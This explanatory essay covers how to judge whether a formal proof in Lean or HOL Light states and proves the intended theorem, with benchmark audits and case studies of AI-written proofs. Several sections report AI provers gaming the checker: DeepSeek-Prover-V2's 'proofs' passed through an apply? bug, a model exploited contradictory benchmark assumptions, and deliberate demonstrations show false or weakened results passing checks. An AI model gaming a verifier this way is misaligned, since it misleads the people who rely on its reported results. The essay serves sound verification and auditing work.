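
*N*/*r*³ ≤ π/√18 + *c*/*r*

Each sphere has volume 4π/3 and the ball has volume 4π*r*³/3, so *N*/*r*³ is the volume of the spheres divided by the volume of the ball. As *r* grows, *c*/*r* approaches zero, which leaves the usual bound. Some of the counted spheres stick out of the ball. Adams noted that this makes no difference in the limit, but did not justify that claim in the audit.

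He then read the definition of `packing`, which correctly requires any two different centres of spheres of radius 1 to be at least 2 apart. The condition that the centres be different, written `~(u = v)`, is easy to overlook. Without it, every centre would have to be at least 2 away from itself, so only the empty set would be a packing and the "Kepler conjecture" would be trivial.

Adams stopped after these two definitions, which use others, such as `ball`, `dist` (the distance between two points) and `CARD` (the number of elements in a set), that he left for a full audit. His work showed that the ported proof leads to the displayed theorem without new axioms, but it did not fully establish what the theorem means. He had also taken part in Flyspeck and acknowledged that his audit was not independent.

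He also showed how hard it is to find cheating by reading scripts. He made a trigonometry lemma false by changing a square to a fourth power, and still got HOL Light to accept it. The altered script used a function called `eval`, already present in the project, to turn an ordinary OCaml value into a theorem. The name `eval` appeared more than 30 other times in Flyspeck's scripts for unrelated purposes, so a text search would have returned mostly harmless results. Porting exposed the trick because the altered script did not build in the version of HOL Light that records inferences.

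A full audit would have had to combine about 600 HOL Light sessions and an Isabelle calculation. Adams thought this feasible with perhaps a month of computing, once someone had reworked the Isabelle part.

### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

Some recent statements require far more reading. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard gave two examples on the Xena blog:

| Statement | Definitions outside Mathlib |
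|---|---|
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 crucial lines, among more than 250,000 imported |
| Hodge conjecture | more than 10,000 lines |

All finite groups are built from simple groups, which the classification sorts into 18 infinite families and 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no family. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), AI agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean for the project in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million declarations. A judge can skip more than 99.9% of this code, but the remaining 5,600 lines include the definitions of all the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks.

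Those definitions come from the Tau Ceti library. According to the Lean FRO and Mathlib Initiative's *Tau Ceti* page, people direct and review the library's plans, but AI systems write all its code. A judge can stop reading at this library only if someone has checked the definitions. Buzzard trusts Mathlib because human experts check it carefully, but he had not met anyone who claimed to have done the same for Tau Ceti's sporadic groups.

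The Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, needs even more code before anyone can attempt a proof. Mathlib does not yet define some of the concepts in the statement, such as the cycle class map, so formalizing it required defining them first.

Even a short statement can be difficult for a referee who does not know Lean. In the December 2025 discussion that Rute began, Timothy Chow wrote that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint, even with a cooperative author. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes their code. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* website lets readers click from one definition to the next, but carries a warning that people still have to verify that the statements are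 faithful. The organizers of Lean's formalization leaderboard keep the reading short by preferring problems that need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib.

### Raw printing by an external checker

For step 4, a judge can print Lean definitions without Lean's printer. The judge exports the compiled terms, as comparator does, and runs an external checker on them. The checker checks the proofs and prints any declarations the judge asks for. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the judge doesn't have to trust the exporter, because the checker prints the terms it checked.

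The judge controls the output through a configuration file. These lines, based on the example in *nanoda lib*, the documentation of the checker nanoda, request the two declarations from the reading list:

```
"pp_declars": ["Submission.goldbach", "Submission.Nat.Prime"],
"pp_options": {
  "explicit": true,
  "notation": false,
  "universes": true,
  "proofs": true
}
```

A notation command in the source file changes tables that Lean's parser and printer use. The export contains only the terms, and the external checker prints them by its own rules. The theorem that Lean displays as `2 + 2 = 5` therefore appears in the checker's output as an equation about `plus`. When implicit arguments are printed, the output also shows the divisibility relation hidden in `¬3 ≤ 4`.

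The submitter still chooses the names, and a raw printer reproduces the Greek rho in `Ρrime`, so the judge also has to check the characters in the export. Raw output is also tiring to read, since even `2 + 2 = 4` has 38 items in that form. Adams wanted auditors to see ordinary notation because decoding primitive syntax is slow and causes its own mistakes. HOL Zero's printer is designed to display readable formulas without ambiguity.

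Adding Lean's notation to an external checker's printer would be harder. *Future work and open issues*, a chapter of the guide to Lean's kernel, says the checker would have to reproduce Lean's macros and syntax extensions, which would add a lot of code for the judge to trust. In a January 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, nanoda's developer, Chris Bailey, wrote that the community had no standard for such printers yet.

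A judge can avoid reading much of the raw output by reading a short extracted file of the kind Rute suggested, provided the file imports only trusted libraries and contains no custom notation. The raw output is then useful mainly for explaining any mismatch that comparator finds.

### Testing definitions and proving facts about them

A judge who cannot read every definition closely can look for other evidence that it is right. Suppose a submission defines prime numbers by checking only the divisors below 10:

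```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d < 10, 1 < d → d ∣ p → d = p
```

This definition wrongly accepts 121, which is 11 × 11, but tests on smaller numbers would not reveal the mistake. It gives the right answer for every number up to 120, because every composite number in that range is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. A test shows only that the definition is right for the value tested. Tests are useful for catching mistakes about special cases such as 0 and 1, but many definitions in advanced mathematics are difficult or impossible to evaluate.

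A **sanity theorem** states a property that the intended object should have, and usually covers infinitely many cases. An example for primes is Euclid's lemma, which states that if a prime divides *ab*, it divides *a* or *b*. Nobody can prove this for `IsPrime`, which accepts 121, because 121 divides 11 × 11 but not 11. If a submitter proves the lemma for another definition that accepts only numbers above 1, every number that definition accepts is prime. The definition might still reject some primes.

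How much this matters depends on the theorem. Goldbach's conjecture becomes easier to prove if the definition of "prime" accepts too many numbers and harder if it rejects some primes, so Euclid's lemma is enough. If a theorem begins "for every prime *p*", the risk is a definition that rejects some primes, and the judge needs a proof that it accepts them all.

The submitter can write the sanity theorems, because the kernel checks their proofs too. The judge has to read their statements and check that they concern the same definition. In the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers distinguished between proving enough basic facts to be confident that a definition means what it should and proving enough to make it convenient to use. Yaël Dillies was writing such facts for random graphs and planar graphs, with funding from Google DeepMind.

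Lean translates recursive functions into a form that is hard to recognize in raw output. When a few properties determine an object completely, the judge can ask for proofs of those properties instead. For example, only the factorial function satisfies both 0! = 1 and (*n* + 1)! = (*n* + 1) × *n*! for every *n*.

Proving that a definition is equivalent to a trusted one, such as `∀ p, IsPrime p ↔ Nat.Prime p`, shows that the definition is correct. For this `IsPrime`, the equivalence fails at 121. If no trusted definition exists, two people can write definitions independently and prove them equivalent. This rules out a mistake that only one of them made, but both could have misunderstood the concept in the same way.

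Independent definitions already exist for part of the classification. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families. It also proves how many elements each group has and, with stated exceptions, that the group is simple. These two facts identify a sporadic group, because the classification implies that no other simple group has the same number of elements. Some members of the infinite families share a size, and Höhn distinguished two such families by counting classes of elements that are their own inverses. A proof that Tau Ceti's versions are isomorphic to Höhn's (have the same structure) would support Tau Ceti's definitions of those 15 sporadic groups, leaving 11 to check, including the largest, the Monster.

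For now, Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If the library had defined the wrong group in place of the Monster, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and nobody could prove it in a sound system. But a definition that accepts too many groups would make the claim easier to prove. An honest team has no reason to write 43 million lines if a loose definition allows a short proof. A dishonest submitter could deliberately write a loose definition and hide the short proof among millions of unnecessary lines.

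## Correctly displayed statements that say the wrong thing

Even when a judge has found every definition and displayed each one accurately, the theorem may still be the wrong one. The author may have left out a condition, chosen the wrong number system or formalized a weaker result. Such a statement is misformalized and needs different checks from a misrepresented one.

### Telling the two faults apart

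To tell which fault a statement has, a judge can show an expert on the proof assistant both the ordinary display and a fully explicit version, with full names, types, hidden arguments and definitions. If the ordinary display misleads the expert and the explicit version corrects the mistake, the statement is misrepresented. If the expert reads both versions the same way, but that reading does not match the informal claim, the statement is misformalized.

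Kevin Buzzard gives an example of misformalization on the Xena blog, shown here with different variable names:

```
import Mathlib

def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but in Lean `ℕ` includes 0. Setting *x*, *y* and *z* to 0 and *k* to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the code because it only defines a proposition, without claiming to prove it. The opposite has a short proof:

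```
theorem not_fermat : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The explicit version of Buzzard's statement adds only the usual types and instances, so a Lean expert learns nothing new from it. The author has to fix the statement itself by requiring *x* and *y* to be greater than 0.

Since this version is false, nobody can prove it. Statements that are too weak are a greater risk for a judge, because they are easier to prove than the real claim. But a false statement can also weaken a theorem that assumes it, because anyone can prove "if `FermatsLastTheorem`, then *X*" for every *X*.

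### Borderline cases

A definition with a misleading name can fall on either side of the line:

```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := n ∣ ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d

theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n : ℕ, n % 2 = 1 ∧ IsPerfect n :=
  ⟨1, rfl, Nat.one_dvd _⟩
```

The theorem appears to answer the famous question of whether an odd perfect number exists. The divisors of a perfect number add up to exactly twice the number, as 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 does for 6. The definition of `IsPerfect` allows the sum to be any multiple of the number, so 1 qualifies. A careful expert knows that `IsPerfect` isn't Mathlib's name for this concept and that its meaning depends on the submitted definition. The statement is therefore misformalized. If the submitter had used a namespace to make the same definition appear as `Nat.Perfect`, Mathlib's name, the statement would be misrepresented.

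Other cases depend on what the reader knows about the system. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects true results that surprise mathematicians new to type theory. One gives the value of the Riemann zeta function at 1, where mathematicians leave the function undefined. This value results from Lean's convention that dividing by zero gives zero. A Lean expert reads the theorem correctly, but many other mathematicians would not, so the display is not fully faithful in Adams's sense. A judge unfamiliar with the system's conventions needs help from someone who knows them.

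### Errors in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for misformalized statements in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The audit covered 13 versions of the collections, with 10,318 problems in total.

The auditors wrote programs that inspect the internal term of each statement. One program looks for subtractions *a* − *b* of natural numbers, tries to prove that *b* is at most *a*, and issues a warning if it fails. Others search for counterexamples or try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions.

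The programs issued 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. Neither number is an error rate, because the versions overlap and one statement can trigger several warnings. Half of the 398 are axioms declared in ProverBench, which is a different fault from misformalization. But the programs also fail to detect many omitted conditions, so the true number of misformalized statements could be higher.

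A problem in FormalMath shows how a statement can become false. It concerns two sets, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers:

- *M* contains every number of the form *a*² + 1
- *N* contains every number of the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5

The problem asks for a proof that *M* is a proper subset of *N*. In ordinary arithmetic *N* is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and *M* is {2, 5, 10, …}, so the claim is true. The Lean version uses natural numbers, whose subtraction stops at zero. For *b* = 1, 2 or 3, *b*² − 4*b* becomes 0, so *b*² − 4*b* + 5 is 5. *N* becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which doesn't contain 2. Since 2 is in *M*, the formal claim is false.

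An early CombiBench problem had the opposite error. It concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is *N*. The formal statement expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number below *N* be a period. But in Lean, 0 is a period of every word, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and an AI model used the contradiction to "prove" the theorem without any combinatorics. The statement should have excluded only periods greater than 0 and less than *N*.

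A ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that any group of order 312 has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* that divides 312. The Lean version omits the requirement that *p* be prime, so a solver can choose *p* = 1 and use the trivial subgroup.

These errors can lower or raise AI provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects and ran two provers on both versions. The originals were impossible to prove, so both provers scored zero. On the corrected versions, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Correcting statements in ProofNet that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

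The audit wrongly lists a linear algebra exercise as defective. The Lean version does not require the vector space to be finite-dimensional, a condition the auditors call essential. But the result holds in every dimension if one assumes the axiom of choice, as Mathlib does, so the Lean statement is a true generalization of the exercise.

### Lean code for a different theorem

A formal statement can be correct and still not be the one readers care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 results with code and found that for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

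Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement, but anyone who wants to rely on the paper's headline result has to check the written proof.

The figure of 38 is one expert's approximate count, and it does not refer to errors in the Lean code. Readers are misled only if they assume that "comes with Lean code" means "Lean checked the main theorem".

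### Goldbach's conjecture with truncated subtraction

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misformalized Goldbach's conjecture to find out whether Lean's strictest checks would accept the result. The experiment used Mathlib's definition of primes, ordinary arithmetic and no additional axioms. It changed only the equation *p* + *q* = *n*. A statement along these lines has the same effect:

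```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (e : n % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
      p + q - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num,
    by omega⟩
```

When subtracting natural numbers would give a negative result, Lean returns 0, so it evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. For natural numbers, *p* + *q* − *n* = 0 therefore means only that *p* + *q* is at most *n*, whereas for integers it means that *p* + *q* = *n*. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy the natural-number equation for every *n* from 6 up.

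The theorem is true as written, and all six kernel checks in Comparator Live, a version of comparator, accepted it. Comparing the terms could not reveal the weak equation, because the challenge file must have contained the same one.

Karazoupis then tested the pair (3, 3) on 999,998 even numbers, and it gave the wrong sum for 999,997 of them. The large count adds little, because the pair can only be correct for 6. The experiment shows that a misleading statement can pass every check, but not how often this happens in practice. Although the statement was meant to mislead, the display does not misrepresent it, since both the subtraction and the type of *n* are visible.

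### Whether faithful translation is possible at all

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents had found the proof, which settles one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open. Lean has checked the proof. According to OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the theorem states that for every positive viscosity, some smooth starting conditions and smooth external forces allow no smooth solution with bounded energy for all time.

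This matches one of the official versions of the problem. But Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Comparing the Lean statement with the official wording can't settle that dispute, because it is about whether the official problem is the right one to pose.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that Lean has shown the theorem to be correct, but are concerned with the written proof that OpenAI published alongside the code. They distinguish two tasks for an AI system. The easier one is to produce any Lean proof that compiles, given a correct formal statement and an informal proof. The other is to translate the whole text faithfully, including every lemma and argument. Success at the easier task does not show that the written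 proof is correct.

For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

They found similar mismatches in the Navier-Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper describes how smooth an input must be to control an output. To bound the first *m* derivatives of the output, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so it proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different method. Neither mismatch weakens the main theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work cannot cite the Lean code as support for it.

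The paper also argues that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". The argument has five steps:

1. A textbook takes a polynomial *p* with integer coefficients. It defines *N* as the least natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.
2. If *N* exists, the remark is true and easy to translate. But *N* may not exist. The equation *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0, for example, has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0 for every *n*. The symbol *r* then refers to nothing, and Bastounis and colleagues hold that no translation of the remark is faithful.
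3. Lean may accept a translation anyway. Mathlib's function `sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, but returns 0 if the set is empty. This makes *N* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1, and the equation holds.
4. A translator that is always right must therefore determine whether *N* exists. Polynomials with nine unknowns can encode the behaviour of any computer program. Determining whether *N* exists is then as hard as determining whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. No algorithm can do this in every case, even if it can look up whether any particular run of a program will stop.
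5. Longer chains of "for every" and "there exists" in the definition of *N* produce harder questions, with no upper limit. No single level of the standard hierarchy of difficulty covers them all.

The mathematics is sound, but "harder than any computational problem" applies only to a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text and may never reply "I don't know". Human translators cannot meet that standard either. In an ordinary paper, an author who writes "the least *n*" usually has a reason to think one exists, and a translator can ask what that reason is.

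A translator can also avoid the question by making the textbook's assumption explicit. Here `B n` means that the equation has no solution for *n*:

```
theorem square (N : ℕ) (h : IsLeast {n | B n} N) (r : ℚ)
    (hr : r = 1 / (N + 1)) :
    (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

This compiles whether or not *N* exists, and the reader can see what it assumes. Bastounis and colleagues could object that the textbook describes a particular number and does not say "if". Whether that objection succeeds depends on what counts as a faithful formalization. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) argues that the field has no shared, precise definition, and that any formalization depends on a chosen vocabulary and background theory. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) says that an ambiguous sentence can have several faithful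 translations. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to Bastounis and colleagues.

The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in the Navier-Stokes proof. They have a simpler cause, which the paper identifies: the AI system only had to produce code that Lean would accept, so it could change the argument.

A project by Meta offers better evidence of the practical difficulty. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized. Jack McCarthy, a reader on the Lean community's forum, could not find a single one of those statements without a fatal error, though his finding covers only that one book. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly by asking other AI systems.

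### Reviewing the statement

Better printing does not help with any of these errors. Turning on every display option for the Goldbach statement reveals only that the minus sign means subtraction of natural numbers, which a Lean expert already knew. Comparing terms helps only if the judge's own statement is right. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the informal claim, and a few simple tests can direct their attention:

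| Statement | Defect | Has a proof? | What exposes the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | allows zero | no | trying small values |
| *M* is part of *N* | subtraction stops at zero | no | trying small values |
| repeating word | counts 0 as a period | yes | deriving a contradiction from the assumptions |
| group of order 312 | *p* need not be prime | yes | trying *p* = 1 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | subtraction stops at zero | yes | looking for subtractions that may stop at zero |
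| Paper 194 | covers only Corollary 5.4 | yes | reading the paper alongside the code |

Programs can run some of these tests. The benchmark audit's counterexample search tries integers from −10 to 10, among other values. Isabelle's Nitpick and Quickcheck also look for counterexamples. The audit's test for subtraction would flag the Goldbach statement, because nothing guarantees that *n* is at most *p* + *q*. A counterexample search would find nothing, since the weakened statement is true.

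AI models can look for mismatches in meaning, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked several models to compare 92 informal problems with their Lean versions and check for six kinds of error. GPT-5.2, since superseded, found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. The models were worst at noticing when a statement looked complete but expressed the wrong idea. The models can help a judge decide what to read first, but the absence of an alarm is no reason to skip an important statement.

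The reviewer should write down what the formal statement means before rereading the informal claim. Someone who has just read "every even number is the sum of two primes" is likely to read `p + q - n = 0` as `p + q = n`, while starting from the Lean code requires working out what the subtraction does.

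## Proofs submitted by AI systems

A person deliberately placed a subtraction in the weakened version of Goldbach's conjecture to mislead readers. An AI prover can produce an equally misleading file without intending to, because its training rewards any file the checker accepts.

Developers often train provers by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the kinds of answer that pass more likely. A bogus proof that passes gets the same reward as a valid one. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a discussion that Rute (2025) began, GasStationManager predicted that any model trained this way will use an exploit once it finds one, "because as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs".

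An accepted proof is more likely to exploit a fault in the checker when the problem is hard, and hard problems are the ones people most want solved. If a model finds a genuine proof of a hard problem once in a million attempts and exploits a fault once in 100,000, it will produce about ten bogus proofs for every genuine one. On an easier problem that the model solves one time in ten, the same fault would account for only about one accepted proof in 10,000.

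A judge also learns less from knowing who the author is. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes that OpenAI's 722 papers list only the company as author, which is highly unusual in mathematics. Relying on reputation can also lead a judge to dismiss a real proof. A stranger emailed Kevin Buzzard about a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof was real, but Buzzard took the sender for a crank, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

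That proof, by the AI company Anthropic's model Claude, has about 13 million lines. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take one person about 18 years of full-time work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) mentions a project that aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. The project's founder talks of the next trillion lines.

### Why Lean's manual calls these proofs malicious

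The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious without giving a reason, but its definition of an honest attempt suggests one. An honest author aims to create a valid proof, and nobody can confirm that training gave a model that aim rather than just a habit of passing the checker. The file may exploit a bug in either case, so the judge needs the same protection.

The label indicates which checks a judge should run and implies no wrongdoing by the developer. A competent reviewer can remove the label from a short proof by reading the code. In a discussion that Rute began in December 2025, Timothy Chow suggested finer categories, distinguishing a model without malicious intent that is good at finding subtle bugs from a government promoting a weak encryption scheme. Chow advised judges to state which adversary they mean. The manual's single category is cruder,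 but a judge can apply it without knowing anything about the model.

### DeepSeek's missing theorems

The clearest documented case involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In April 2025 it solved a record 49 problems on PutnamBench, a collection based on a university mathematics competition. The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025) that both proofs in an appendix to the company's paper relied on `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance.

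The tactic `apply?` searches the library for results that might help. If none of them finishes the proof, the tactic fills the gap with `sorry`, and Lean should print a warning. Pietro Monticone ran both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and confirmed that they were incomplete.

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the problem to a few lines, which Kim Morrison simplified further:

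```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?

example : False := f   -- error: unknown identifier 'f'
```

Lean 4.9.0 shows no error or warning for the theorem, so it appears to have proved `False`. The last line fails because Lean never stored a theorem called `f`. Zhu traced the cause through Lean's source code:

1. `apply?` fills the gap with a special `sorry` that signals that a component has already reported an error. In fact, `apply?` has reported nothing.
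2. `Type _` introduces a universe level that the theorem's statement does not mention, which is an error.
3. The message for this second error contains the special `sorry`, so Lean suppresses the message.
4. The error still stops Lean before it sends the theorem to the kernel or warns about the `sorry`.

Morrison called this a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug, because no later proof can use `f`. It also differs from a misrepresented statement, because Lean displays the statement correctly and misleads the reader only about whether a proof exists.

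Several standard checks missed the fault:

| Check in Lean 4.9.0 | Result for `f` |
|---|---|
| messages in the editor | none |
| `lake build`, with warnings counted as failures | passes |
| lean4checker | passes, because it finds no theorem to recheck |
| `#print axioms f` | error, because `f` does not exist |
| Rob Lewis's grading tool | "Declaration not found in submission" |

The fault affected three of DeepSeek's proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench. The PutnamBench proofs used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function on cardinal numbers that introduces a universe level in the same way. DeepSeek had relied on a program that passes code to Lean and returns Lean's messages, so a proof counted as successful if no messages came back.

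People disagreed about how to describe what had happened. Patrick Massot thought the main bug was in DeepSeek's own process, which never confirmed that the kernel had accepted the proofs. Zhu thought the model had found the fault through a huge number of random attempts and then exploited it. Rute was surprised that the model hadn't used `apply?` more often, since it could have "solved" everything that way.

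Rute noted from DeepSeek's paper that the combination of `apply?` and `Cardinal.toNat` was common in the smaller version of the model. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites the model's developers as reporting that this version exploited a vulnerability in Lean 4.9.0. A recurring pattern is more likely to be behavior that training reinforced than a single accident, but it is not evidence of an intention to deceive.

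Lean 4.13.0 had removed this form of the bug before DeepSeek published its results. In May 2025, Zhu found a variant that still worked, and Lean's developers fixed it within days.

The fault had little effect on the miniF2F score. Deming Xu searched the published solutions and found `apply?` in only one file. *ProofGate* reports that an automated audit of 635 miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another model, Kimina-Prover, found no `sorry`. The known bad proof should have failed that audit, so either DeepSeek had withdrawn it by then or the audit missed it.

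### Other AI cases and deliberate demonstrations

In July 2025 the AI company Harmonic announced Lean proofs of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs used `native_decide`, so they relied on Lean's compiler, which readers might not have assumed. According to Niels Voss's history in Rute's thread, Morrison reviewed each use by hand and judged them fine, though a bit scary because the compiled code had produced internal errors. Nobody found a false result in Harmonic's proofs.

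An AI model "proved" the CombiBench problem about repeating words by exploiting a mistake already in the benchmark, so it did not have to change the statement.

People produced the more elaborate deceptions on purpose, sometimes with AI help:

| Apparent result | Who produced it | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| three benchmark problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, in ordinary use | Lean had stored no theorem |
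| a fact about repeating words | an AI model, in ordinary use | the assumptions contradicted each other |
| 1 + 0 = 0 | Jason Rute, as a demonstration | a new instance changed addition |
| the Collatz conjecture is false | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | the kernel had a bug |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Trail of Bits, as a demonstration | compiled code gave a wrong answer |
| Goldbach's conjecture | Karazoupis, as an experiment | the equation used truncated subtraction |

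No AI model in the documented cases from 2025 and 2026 disguised a statement with look-alike characters, custom notation or a redefined name. In December 2025 Rute wrote that AI exploitation of Lean's quirks "has been rare so far".

But the record may understate the problem. Most benchmarks supply the statement and require only a proof, so a model has little to gain by altering the statement. Companies also don't have to publish what their models try during training. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers without making clear whether its staff looked for them or its models came across them while cheating.

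### Checking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude wrote the proof between August 7 and 17, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a judge can understand it without reading any of Claude's definitions.

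The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which checks each theorem separately and takes the results it depends on as given. When the platform marked the final theorem "Proved", the parts had not yet been through Lean together. A Claude agent told the team that the honest description at that point was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Anthropic's team then carried out a series of checks:

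1. The morning after the run, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source outside the platform.
2. The next day, the team built them as a single Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on `sorry` or on any axiom other than Lean's usual three. It also derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the one in the project.
3. Comparator matched the theorem to a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel.
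4. The independent checker nanoda accepted every declaration. The team had modified nanoda to run faster, but published the changes, which leave its logical rules alone.

The second kernel was a useful precaution, because Lean's developers had fixed Kumar's bug only ten days before the run began, and nanoda had never had it. Unlike this proof, the one-screen "proof" that Trail of Bits published five days after Anthropic's announcement depends on a fourth axiom.

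Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize the same theorem, examined the code as an outsider. He recounts on the Xena blog that he tried to compile it in a sandbox on his own computer and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. Anthropic reports that a clean build on similar hardware takes 5 hours and 52 minutes.

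Buzzard also ran the standard checking tool and looked for signs of cheating. The Next Web reports that he asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent returned about 100 lines. He read them himself and found that they defined a convenience tactic. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely.

An agent can overlook a line, and the borrowed machine belonged to Anthropic, whose work Buzzard was checking. A judge who distrusted the company would want to repeat the checks on independent hardware. Anyone with a large enough machine can do so, because Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* links to the full proof.

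These checks cover the final theorem, but other names in the project can still be misleading. Some results are named after famous theorems by mathematicians such as Mazur and Ribet, although Claude proved only the special cases it needed. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. The name `Gamma` was also ambiguous, because Mathlib uses it for both a function on complex numbers and a family of matrix groups. Lean reported an error, and Claude decided to use the full name.

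### How far to trust AI-written proofs

Hales begins his discussion of Lean's reliability with its logic. He cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms. Mathematicians who trust set theory therefore have good reason to trust Lean's logic. This helps answer Pollack's question "Is it a theorem?" but not "What theorem is it?"

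On the Xena blog, Buzzard argues that Lean code does not guarantee that a paper is correct, but that kernel bugs and cheating models do not make the code nearly worthless either. He proposes a series of questions to ask about a repository, particularly an AI-generated one, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and then whether the code compiles. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody has yet worked through all the questions, although Buzzard has no reason to expect failures. Three of the papers without Lean code turned out to contain a sign error.

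Others doubt that proof assistants can withstand a determined adversary. When someone proposed paying automatic rewards for Lean proofs in November 2024, Mario Carneiro objected that Lean was not designed for that purpose and that money would encourage people to look for exploits. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two researchers, Max and Thomas. Max predicts that by September 2027 an AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean users before anyone finds the flaw.

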